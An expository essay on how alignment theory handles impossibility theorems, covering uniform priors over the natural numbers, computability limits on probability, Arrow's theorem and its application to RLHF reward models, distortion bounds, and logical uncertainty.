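# When conditions on rational agents conflict: how alignment theory should treat impossibility theorems

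## What an impossibility theorem says and the possible responses

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that do what their designers and users want. Most people in the field train, test and monitor existing systems. A smaller group works on alignment theory, which uses mathematics to study what a trustworthy reasoner or decision-maker would be like: how it would weigh evidence, choose among options, judge its own reasoning and respond when someone wants to switch it off. These theorists usually begin by writing down conditions that such an agent should meet. Sometimes they, or people in a neighbouring subject, prove that no agent can meet them all.

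An impossibility theorem proves that no object in a given class satisfies every condition on a list. The objects might be voting rules, assignments of probability, or agents. The most famous example is Arrow's theorem, on combining many people's rankings into one. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty limits that bear on AI, though not all of them have proofs.

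An impossibility theorem shows that the conditions on a list cannot all hold, but it doesn't establish which one is false. If conditions A, B and C cannot hold together, then anyone sure of A and B must reject C, and anyone sure of B and C must reject A. The proof is the same in both cases, so the confidence in the conditions they keep must come from something else. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) compares the conditions to the dials of a combination lock. The proof shows that one combination fails to open it, and there are others to try.

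An impossibility theorem can depend on an assumption that is not among its stated conditions. Physicists once overlooked such an assumption, as Dardashti recounts in *No-Go Theorems* (2021). In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five stated conditions, that two kinds of symmetry in particle physics could combine only in a trivial way, and attempts to combine them largely stopped. By 1974 three separate groups had combined them without setting out to. They had used a more general kind of algebra than the one Coleman and Mandula had assumed but not listed among their conditions.

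### A fair lottery on the natural numbers

A much simpler theorem makes the same structure easy to see. Suppose someone has chosen a natural number (1, 2, 3 and so on), and a reasoner with no other information has to assign probabilities to the possibilities. Statisticians call probabilities assigned before any evidence comes in a "prior".

In standard probability theory, which Andrey Kolmogorov put into axioms in 1933, probabilities are non-negative real numbers, the event that includes every possible outcome has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. An assignment of probabilities is finitely additive if this addition rule holds for any finite number of events. It is countably additive if the rule also holds for infinite sequences of events, so that P(A1 or A2 or A3 ...) = P(A1) + P(A2) + P(A3) + .... Kolmogorov required countable additivity. Wenmackers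 (2023), in *Uniform probability in cosmology*, quotes his admission that he did so "arbitrarily", because it had proved expedient.

Beliefs are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. The best-known argument for coherence uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the bettor but together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51. This person will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. The two bets cost $1.02 and together always return exactly $1.

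Coherence concerns beliefs at a single time. The standard rule for changing beliefs over time is Bayesian updating. When a reasoner learns E, the new probability for A is the old P(A and E) divided by the old P(E). Someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3.

Three conditions on the prior over the natural numbers conflict. The prior should be uniform, giving every number the same probability p; its total should be 1; and it should be countably additive, so that the total is the sum of the individual probabilities. Wenmackers sets out the conflict in two cases. If p is greater than 0, the sum is infinite, and if p is 0, the sum is 0. Since p is a non-negative real number, there are no other cases, so the total cannot be 1.

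When p is positive, finite additivity is enough to produce a contradiction, since the probabilities of any finite set of more than 1/p numbers add up to more than 1. Countable additivity is needed only when p is 0. So a reasoner who gives up countable additivity and keeps the rest must give every number probability 0.

### Four ways out and what they cost

One response is to drop a condition entirely. Without uniformity, the prior can give 1/2 to the number 1, 1/4 to the number 2, 1/8 to the number 3 and so on, which adds up to 1. But this prior puts 1023/1024 of its probability on the first ten numbers without any evidence. Weights that shrink more slowly reduce this bias but can't remove it, because any countably additive prior puts at least 99 percent of its probability on the first n numbers for some n, and the reasoner has to choose that n. Wenmackers reports the philosopher Kevin Kelly's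 conclusion that a scientist who checks a general law case by case with such a prior must expect a counterexample sooner rather than later if the law is false. The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that dropping uniformity was no loss, because he held that a uniform distribution over an infinite set was never legitimate.

We can drop other conditions instead. Some physicists drop the requirement that the weights total 1 and give every number a weight of 1. The even numbers then have infinite total weight, and so do the odd numbers, so we can't calculate the chance of an even number.

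Weakening a condition means requiring a lesser version of it. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, weakened countable additivity to finite additivity. Each number then gets probability 0, the whole set gets 1, and no finite sum contradicts this. Many infinite sets also have a natural value. The share of even numbers among the first n numbers tends to 1/2 as n grows, so the even numbers get 1/2. Other sets have no such limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* gives the example of numbers with an odd number of digits, whose share keeps swinging between about 10 and 90 percent. Mathematicians can extend the assignment to these sets too, but in many conflicting ways, and the proof that extensions exist doesn't show how to construct one.

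Finite additivity causes a problem when two people draw independently from this lottery. Whichever of the two numbers the reasoner sees, only finitely many numbers are as small or smaller, so the other number is larger with probability 1. The reasoner is also open to a Dutch book. A reasoner who gives every number probability 0 regards a $1 bet on any particular number as worthless and will give it away. A bookmaker who collects one such bet for each number is certain to win $1. De Finetti replied that only finite sets of bets should count, and no finite set of these bets guarantees a loss. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, grants that Dutch book arguments seem to demand countable additivity, but generalizes the betting framework slightly so that a reasoner may abandon countable additivity for this lottery. Many theorems about learning in the long run, including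 the strong law of large numbers, also depend on countable additivity.

Changing the model keeps the conditions in spirit but alters the formal setting in which they were stated. The proof above assumed that probabilities are real numbers. Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Wenmackers replaced the real numbers with a larger system that contains infinitesimals, quantities greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every natural number n. In this system, an infinite number α measures the size of the set of natural numbers. Each natural number gets the same nonzero probability, 1/α, and a specially defined infinite sum of these probabilities equals α × 1/α = 1. But this special sum replaces ordinary countable additivity, and the probabilities depend on choices that the lottery does not settle. For example, the probability of drawing an even number is either 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α), depending on how the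 sum is set up.

The remaining response is to keep every condition as a real ideal and accept that any prior must fall short of at least one. This avoids explaining away a condition that seemed right before anyone saw the proof, but it also means that everybody falls short of the ideal. Lopez-Wild (2024), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, raises this objection to standards that no human can meet, under which a careful planner and a person who lives by horoscopes both count as irrational. Anyone who accepts this response therefore needs some way to grade how far agents fall short. Some philosophers reject it on the principle that "ought" implies "can".

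### When a repair meets a second theorem

A theory repaired to avoid one impossibility theorem may conflict with another, and finite additivity conflicts with at least two. One of these uses a stricter reading of "treating all numbers alike", which so far has meant giving each single number the same probability. On the stricter reading, relabelling the numbers should never change a probability, since labels are irrelevant in a fair lottery. The numbers can be split into the odd numbers, the multiples of 4 and the remaining even numbers. Some relabelling carries any of these sets onto any other, so all three have the same probability, which must be 1/3 because together they cover all the numbers. Another relabelling carries the multiples of 4 onto the whole set of even numbers, so the even numbers must also have probability 1/3. But the even numbers consist of two of the three sets, so they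 should have probability 2/3.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) showed that on a countably infinite set, such as the natural numbers, only two finitely additive probabilities stay the same however the elements are relabelled. The more informative one gives 0 to every finite set and 1 to every set that omits only finitely many numbers. It gives no value to the set of even numbers.

The other obstacle is computability. A function is computable if some program always halts with its value. A probability may have endlessly many decimals, so the program only has to halt with an approximation as close as anyone asks for. The input can also be infinite, because it is a set of natural numbers, so the program reads the set one number at a time, finding out whether 1 belongs, whether 2 belongs, and so on. Lopez-Wild proved that no such program computes a merely finitely additive probability, one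 that is finitely but not countably additive.

The lottery shows why. If the program receives the set of all natural numbers and must compute its probability to within 1/4, it must halt with an output of at least 3/4, because the right answer is 1. By then it has read the set only up to some number k. If it instead receives the finite set {1, 2, ..., k}, it halts at the same point with the same output, because the two inputs are identical up to k, but the right answer is now 0. More memory or a faster machine would only make k larger. With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the difficulty disappears, because the numbers beyond k have a combined probability of 1/2^k and the program can stop once that is small enough. Infinitesimals do not help, since the program would still have to distinguish a probability of 1 from an infinitesimal one.

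Lopez-Wild concludes that a computable agent's beliefs, if coherent, must be countably additive. This is right for a prior that covers every set of natural numbers, with sets read one number at a time, and such an agent has to give up uniformity. But the paper states the theorem too broadly, for any "countably generated algebra" (roughly, any family of sets built up from a countable stock). A counterexample is the family containing only the finite sets and the sets that omit finitely many numbers. Each of these sets can be described by a finite list of its members or of the numbers it omits. A program that reads these descriptions can assign probability 0 to the first kind and 1 to the second, which gives a prior that is computable and finitely but not countably additive. This prior is also the more informative of Pruss's two survivors, though it assigns no probability to the set of even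 numbers.

Impossibility results also apply to agents that go back to Kolmogorov's axioms. Ackerman, Freer and Roy showed in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2010) that a computable prior can have conditional probabilities that no program computes, so a program cannot always carry out Bayesian updating, even when it can compute the prior.

### Proofs, preferences and idealized agents

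Computability has a counterpart in logic that matters a great deal for agents that reason about mathematics or about computer programs, including themselves. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers. A sentence is provable in PA if a finite chain of logical steps leads to it from the axioms, and refutable if such a chain leads to its negation. Kurt Gödel showed that, if PA is consistent, some sentences are neither provable nor refutable. Logicians call these sentences undecidable. A program can print every provable sentence eventually, but no program can determine, for each sentence, whether it will ever be printed, so an agent searching for a proof cannot in general find out that none exists.

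Theories of choice start with a preference ordering, which is a ranking of options. Preferences are transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal in value. If preferences meet these conditions and a few others, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

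Nobody has built an agent that fits these definitions exactly. Engineers train current AI systems on data rather than writing down the systems' beliefs and preferences as axioms. Theorists use idealized agents partly because nobody knows how future systems will be designed, and a theorem about every agent of some kind holds whatever the agent's design. Idealization also helps show whether a failure is due to limited resources. If an agent with unlimited time and memory cannot meet a list of conditions, better hardware will not help. Brcic and Yampolskiy go further and recommend that safety research start from the limits of AI and work inwards to current technology. The weak point is applying the theorems to real machines, which may satisfy the assumptions only roughly or not at all.

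Conditions also get onto these lists for different reasons. Some are norms of reason, as coherence is for people persuaded by the Dutch book argument. Some are designers' demands, such as that an agent let its operators switch it off, which nobody thinks logic requires. Others are predictions, such as the claim that capable agents will end up with complete preferences because agents without them lose out. The same condition can have more than one of these roles, and the role affects which responses are open. A designer can withdraw a demand, but if training or competition really does push capable agents towards some property, dropping it from the list doesn't change the agents.

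## Combining the preferences of many people

An AI system that serves many people has to act on preferences that conflict. Social choice theory studies rules for turning many people's preferences into one collective decision. Its central result is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950.

Arrow considered rules that take a ranking of the options from every voter and return one social ranking. He wanted such a rule to meet conditions that are now usually put like this:

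- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer whatever rankings the voters submit.
- Social ranking: the answer is always complete and transitive, though it may contain ties.
- Pareto: if every voter ranks x above y, the social ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose strict preferences always reappear in the social ranking, whatever the others submit.

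No rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of voters (two or more). With only two options, majority voting meets them all.

*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) gives the conditions in this form. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that Arrow's original paper assumed, instead of Pareto, that voters never hurt an option by ranking it higher and that the votes can bring about any social order of two options. The Pareto version came with the second edition of Arrow's book.

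### Majority voting can go round in a circle

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three people choosing a colour. Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. These majorities form a cycle, so there is no best colour: each one loses to another. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when we combine them. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

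Majority voting between pairs satisfies Pareto and independence and has no dictator. It fails Arrow's conditions only because the result may not be a ranking. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule with these three properties can fail in the same way. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, show that any rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity produces, for some set of votes, a cycle through every option.

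### From a decisive group to a dictator

The standard proof shows that, under these conditions, smaller and smaller groups have the power to determine the social ranking. Call a group of voters decisive for x over y if the social ranking puts x above y whenever every member does, however everyone else votes. By the Pareto condition, the group of all voters is decisive for every pair.

If a group gets its way on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees, it is decisive for every pair. Suppose the social ranking puts x above y in one case where everyone in group G prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. By independence, it does so in every such case. Now add a third option, z. Let the members of G rank x above y above z, and let everyone else put y on top and order x and z however they like. The social ranking has x above y by assumption and y above z by Pareto, so it has x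 above z by transitivity. Only the members of G had to prefer x to z, and by independence the position of y doesn't affect how x and z are ranked. So G is decisive for x over z, and similar steps show that it is decisive for every other pair.

The rest of the proof shows that any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. We split the group into two parts and suppose the voters form a Condorcet cycle: the first part ranks x, y, z; the second part ranks y, z, x; and everyone outside the group ranks z, x, y. The whole group prefers y to z, so the social ranking has y above z. If it also has y above x, which only the second part prefers, then by the spreading argument the second part is decisive for every pair. If not, x is at least level with y and therefore above z. Only the first part prefers x to z, so the first part is decisive. With finitely many voters,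 we can repeat this until one person is left, and that person is a dictator.

Arrow's theorem applies to any real population, but it depends on the number of voters being finite. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that with infinitely many voters, some rules meet all of Arrow's conditions. Their decisive groups behave like the sets of probability 1 under a finitely additive probability that gives each single voter 0. Nobody can write such a rule down explicitly, for the same reason that nobody could explicitly construct the fair lottery's extensions.

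### Letting a third option matter

Independence is the condition that common voting rules most often violate. The Borda count gives an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it and adds up the points. Suppose two people rank red, blue, green and three people rank blue, red, green. Blue wins with 8 points to red's 7. Now suppose the two red supporters move green above blue. Red still has 7 points, but blue drops to 6 and green has 2, so red wins even though no voter has changed their ranking of red relative to blue.

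Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that, in the second set of votes, blue would beat red by three votes to two if green were not on the ballot. Adding green, which nobody puts first, makes red win. The outcome therefore depends on who draws up the list of options. Voters can also gain by voting insincerely. If the three blue supporters pretend to prefer green to red, blue wins with 6 points, against 5 for green and 4 for red.

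Insincere voting is not special to Borda. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when at least three options can win, every non-random rule for choosing a single winner either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting. There is also a case for letting voters' rankings of green affect the social order of red and blue. Someone who places green between red and blue may well care more about the difference between them than someone who ranks them next to each other, and the independence condition rules out using this evidence. The economist Eric Maskin argued in 2025 that Arrow's condition is too strict for this reason. He weakened it so that the social order of two options may also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. With this change and some standard requirements of equal treatment, the Borda count is the only rule that meets all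 the conditions.

### Narrower domains, looser rankings and lotteries

We could instead require an answer for only some sets of votes. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as levels of a tax, and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such "single-peaked" voters, majority voting always gives a transitive ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. The colour example doesn't meet this condition however the colours are arranged, because a single-peaked voter never ranks the middle of three options last, and each colour is last for someone. But many disagreements have more than one dimension. A chatbot's answer can be more or less blunt, cautious and detailed, and once two dimensions matter, majority voting can produce cycles again.

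Weakening transitivity can avoid a dictator, but it tends to leave someone with a veto. Suppose we require transitivity only of strict preferences, so that x can tie with y and y with z while x ranks above z. One rule of this kind ranks one option above another only if every voter does, and otherwise treats them as tied. It has no dictator, but every voter has a veto, and Ana, Bob and Carla get a three-way tie. Gibbard proved that every rule of this kind has an oligarchy, meaning a group that gets its way whenever its members agree and whose members can each block a strict preference opposed to their own. If we require only that strict preferences never form a cycle, later theorems show that, under some extra assumptions, somebody still has a veto.

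We can also choose at random. A lottery gives each option a probability, and a maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats. This means that if we draw one option from each of the two lotteries and ask a random voter to compare them, the maximal lottery's option wins at least as often as it loses. For Ana, Bob and Carla, the maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third. An option that beats every other by a majority gets probability 1, so in the five-person example blue wins with or without green.

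Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic voting system that gets around Arrow's theorem, citing a 2020 result by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt. That result replaces Arrow's transitivity condition with continuity and convexity, which are enough to guarantee a best lottery, and it restricts how people may compare lotteries. Maximal lotteries also have a practical drawback, since whichever colour the draw selects for Ana, Bob and Carla, two of the three would have preferred the same other colour.

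### Counting how strongly people care

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only people's rankings, so a voter who mildly prefers tea and one who is allergic to coffee submit the same ballot. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person prefers an option doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless we can also compare strengths between people. If each person's scale can be separately stretched or shifted without affecting the outcome, one person's numbers for two options carry no more information than their order, and the theorem still holds. With comparisons between people, many rules become possible, including adding up utilities and favouring whoever is worst off.

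John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the best-known argument for adding up individual utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as showing that social preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities if they obey the axioms of expected utility and a condition called Pareto indifference. Pareto indifference requires society to be indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is. The theorem also assumes that each individual's preferences obey the expected-utility axioms.

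Pareto indifference implies that two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utility also have the same social utility, so social utility depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages each person's expected utility, and the expected-utility axioms imply that it averages social utility too. Any function that preserves all such averages is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so social utility must have this form.

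Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it concerns one fixed set of preferences, not how the social ranking should change when people's preferences do. It also doesn't determine the weights. If we set them by a convention, such as scaling everyone's utilities so that their best option counts as 1 and their worst as 0, then adding a new worst option can change the social ranking of two others, and independence fails again. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of people. A later section covers the further conflicts that arise in theorems about populations of different sizes.

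The most disputed premise is that society's preferences should obey expected utility theory. Peter Diamond objected to it in 1967. Suppose two people have equal claims to a single dose of medicine. Many of us would rather toss a coin than hand the dose to one of them. An equally weighted sum of their utilities gives both options the same value, because it depends only on what people end up with and not on whether they had a fair chance.

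### Fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote

Developers of language models face this problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical reward, and then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which response a beats response b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))), where r is the reward, and choose the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most likely.

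Fitting a single reward model to many annotators' judgments treats their disagreement as noise around a shared standard. Even when annotators want different things, the model gives each response one number, and numbers always form a complete, transitive ranking. A reward model therefore produces the kind of ranking that Arrow's theorem is about.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the fitted rewards rank responses by the voting rule known as Borda count. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a separate, unconstrained reward for every response. The proof in Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, shows why. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the response's average win rate in the data. The predicted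 rate rises with the reward, so ranking by reward is the same as ranking by average win rate, which is the Borda count on a different scale. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in the 1920s.

In the colour example, red wins 7 of its 10 possible comparisons and blue wins 6, so red gets the higher reward although most people put blue first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with 2,048 artificial comparisons for each set of voters. With all three colours available, standard RLHF made the model answer "red" almost every time. With green removed, it answered "blue". On the cyclic votes of Ana, Bob and Carla, it settled on green alone, although nothing in the data favoured green. A method designed to approximate maximal lotteries answered "blue" in both of the first two cases and gave each colour about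 a third of the time in the cyclic case. The test confirms that the theory describes real training, but it used a single prompt with one-word answers, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur in practice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues were more concerned about strength of preference. In their example, a chatbot advises students applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poor students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20 percent gain 10. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 units, but responses that include it lose 80 percent of comparisons, so training removes it. The Borda order matches the order of average utilities when people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent of one another.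 The grant information breaks this assumption because it matters a great deal to a few people.

Developers can change the voting rule by changing the training procedure. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace annotators' split judgements on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting. This changes the rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design other loss functions (the formulas that training minimizes), each corresponding to a different voting rule.

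Borda's sensitivity to third options is also a more serious problem for language models than for elections, since a model can produce many paraphrases of the same answer. As Halpern and colleagues explain, adding near-copies of one response can change the rewards of others. Ariel Procaccia and coauthors fixed this by giving less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. Their fix depends on the chosen measure of similarity, so developers still have to decide what counts as a copy.

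### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

The Borda count at least satisfies Pareto, but that guarantee assumes that any response can be given any reward. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it computes rewards from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and each voter also ranks responses by some weighted sum of them. They proved that standard fitting, and every other method that minimizes a loss from a broad convex family, can rank b above a even when every voter prefers a. These methods can also miss a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when the model can represent it.

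*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can happen with a small example. There are two features and one voter, who cares mostly about the second feature. Suppose, for example, that response a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01). If the voter's weights are (0.1, 1), the order is a, c, b. Now suppose the fitted weights must have a fixed total size. The comparisons of a with b and of a with c involve large differences in the first feature, so the fit improves most when nearly all the weight goes there. With weights close to (1, 0), c gets a slightly negative reward and falls below b. The voter prefers c to b, but the two responses differ so little that this comparison has little effect on the fit. In realistic cases the total size isn't fixed, but disagreement between voters has a similar effect, since large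 rewards in either direction worsen the fit to somebody's comparisons.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto can still fail when the reward model is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a more flexible neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on the parameters. For a polynomial of degree d, they construct a bad case with d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is eight responses for degree 2. A polynomial of high enough degree could give those eight responses any rewards, which would restore the Borda count's guarantee. So any fixed model of these kinds can fail on some data set, but for any finite set of responses, a flexible enough model avoids the failure. The theorems don't establish how often such cases occur in ordinary data.

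Ge and colleagues propose choosing the ranking directly. Their rule considers the responses that some weighted sum of features can put first without overturning a unanimous preference, and puts first the one with the best Copeland score. It then fills second place and each later place in the same way. The rule satisfies Pareto and matches the majority ranking whenever one exists and the model can represent it. It does not satisfy the condition that two groups which separately arrive at the same ranking should still arrive at it when they vote together. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm for fitting linear rewards that violates the Pareto and majority conditions less often than the standard method on artificial and real data.

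Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard training and change the data. For linear rewards, and under some further assumptions, they show that this restores the Pareto condition if the compared responses always differ by the same amount, and differ in every direction equally often. No real data set looks like this, though developers have some control over which comparisons they collect. Even with such data, the majority condition can still fail.

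Real training also uses a small sample of people. *Representative Social Choice* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu, models the data as randomly drawn pairs of a person and an issue, and treats generalizing from this sample to the whole population as a statistical learning problem.

### How much comparisons leave out

Even a perfect voting rule can use only the information in the votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. They assume that each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose between responses with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on their own utilities, where β measures how reliably they choose what they prefer. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that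 another choice might have given people twice the average utility.

If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For large β this is about β/2. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, people pick the worst possible response over the best 1 percent of the time, so β is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34.

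A bad case with this β shows where the loss comes from. Suppose about 19 percent of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81 percent value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority almost always choose A. The majority's preference is so weak that they still choose A 39 percent of the time. Overall, A wins half of its comparisons, and so does every other response, so the data can't distinguish A from the rest. But A has an average utility of about 0.19, and the others have about 0.08. A method that has to guess from these data will usually pick a response with less than half of A's average utility.

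Nash learning from human feedback trains a model so that people prefer its responses to those of any rival model at least half the time. For a single prompt, the model's distribution over responses is then a maximal lottery. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original one, which considerably changes how the methods compare.

| Method | Free to choose any response | Required to stay close to the original model |
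|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least D | at least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Standard RLHF | more than D, at most D² | can grow exponentially with β |

With β at 4.6, D² is about 5.5. For large β, the guarantee for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning, even without the requirement to stay close to the original model. The exponential growth arises when most comparisons involve a response that the original model almost never produces. The fit then gets that response right at the expense of the ones the model has to choose between. For some ways of pairing up responses, the distortion has no limit. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard RLHF is when the comparisons come from the original model's own responses, which is closer to common practice. These are all worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller.

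The lower bound for all methods depends on asking each person for only one comparison, which cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report results by two research groups showing that, under mild structural assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voter and their proportions. Developers could then aim for whatever measure of social welfare they chose. Getting the richer information Sen described is therefore partly a matter of how developers collect their data.

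### Does Arrow's theorem make alignment to many people impossible?

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) takes Arrow's theorem to mean that no logically coherent definition of society's best interest is at once fair, consistent and non-dictatorial. This overstates the theorem. The Borda count treats all voters alike, always returns a transitive ranking and has no dictator. It violates only independence, which restricts the information a rule may use. Someone could argue that fairness requires independence, but Arrow's proof doesn't establish this, and Maskin's objection is a reason to doubt it.

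A different reply is that an AI system may not need a social ranking at all. A chatbot can answer a prompt without ranking every possible answer for everybody, and it can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show the benefit with an example of two equally common types of user and two responses, where each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed answer or lottery gives an average utility of 1/2, but a system that knows each user's type can achieve 1.

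Their method learns from one comparison per user and allows groups to overlap, so one person can be both a student and a nurse. As the data grow, it achieves the bound D for every group at once, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need more. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning with one lottery for everybody.

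This reply is right about much of what chatbots do, but picking a winner without a full ranking does not get rid of insincere voting, because Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem covers rules that pick only a winner. Drawing a voter at random and following that person's wishes, however, removes the incentive to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, if utilities are linear in some set of features, a single model can have the same expected effect on everyone as such a draw. Personalization can also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, as Halpern and colleagues warn.

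Nor do the voters have to be different people. Some developers train models on a written list of principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter that ranks the responses. A system with a single user then still has preferences to combine. (The philosopher R. A. Briggs has made a similar comparison between voting and the paradoxes of individual choice, which comes up later.)

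The hardest cases are decisions with shared consequences. A system that helps to allocate donated kidneys cannot give every patient the allocation they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues study this example, food donations and other cases. Assuming linear utilities, their method can maximize a weighted sum of everyone's welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the method uses strengths of preference and compares them between people. But somebody has to choose the weights and the limits on harm, and the patients will not all agree on those either.

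## Computable probabilities for mathematical statements

An agent often has to act before it can work out the answer to a mathematical question. For example, a planner may want to predict a long program's output without running it. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme case, the first digit of a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Probably nobody will ever know this digit. But the number is a power of 3, and about 30.1 percent of the powers of 3 begin with a 1, so a reasoner who needs a quick probability that the digit is a 1 should choose about 0.301.

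Uncertainty about a mathematical statement differs from uncertainty about a coin toss, because thinking alone could settle it. Researchers call it logical uncertainty, and the ordinary laws of probability don't allow it. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who is less sure is open to a Dutch book, because a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can take money from anyone who hasn't.

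Propositional coherence requires probabilities to be consistent only with the logic of "and", "or" and "not", so the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Full coherence also requires consistency with everything provable in a theory such as PA, so theorems get probability 1 and refutable sentences get 0.

### No program can separate theorems from refutable sentences

If PA is consistent, no computable assignment gives 1 to every theorem of PA and 0 to every refutable sentence. The proof uses the fact that no program that always halts can sort sentences into two piles with all the theorems in one and all the refutable sentences in the other, even if it may put undecidable sentences in either pile. Logicians call this recursive inseparability ("recursive" is an older word for computable). The weaker fact that no program can decide which sentences are theorems isn't enough,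 because an assignment might also give 1 to some undecidable sentences, and then its values would not reveal which sentences are theorems.

Suppose some program computed such an assignment. We could use it to approximate each sentence's probability to within 1/4, then output "yes" if the approximation is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. The resulting program, which we can call Sorter, would always halt, and would output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence.

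A standard programming trick lets us write a second program, Contrary, that contains a copy of its own code. Contrary constructs the sentence "Contrary outputs 1" and runs Sorter on it, then outputs 0 if Sorter outputs "yes" and 1 if Sorter outputs "no". Sorter always halts, so Contrary does too, and PA can prove the result of any halting computation by going through its steps. If Sorter outputs "yes", PA refutes the sentence, so Sorter should have output "no". If Sorter outputs "no", PA proves the sentence, so Sorter should have output "yes". Sorter is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

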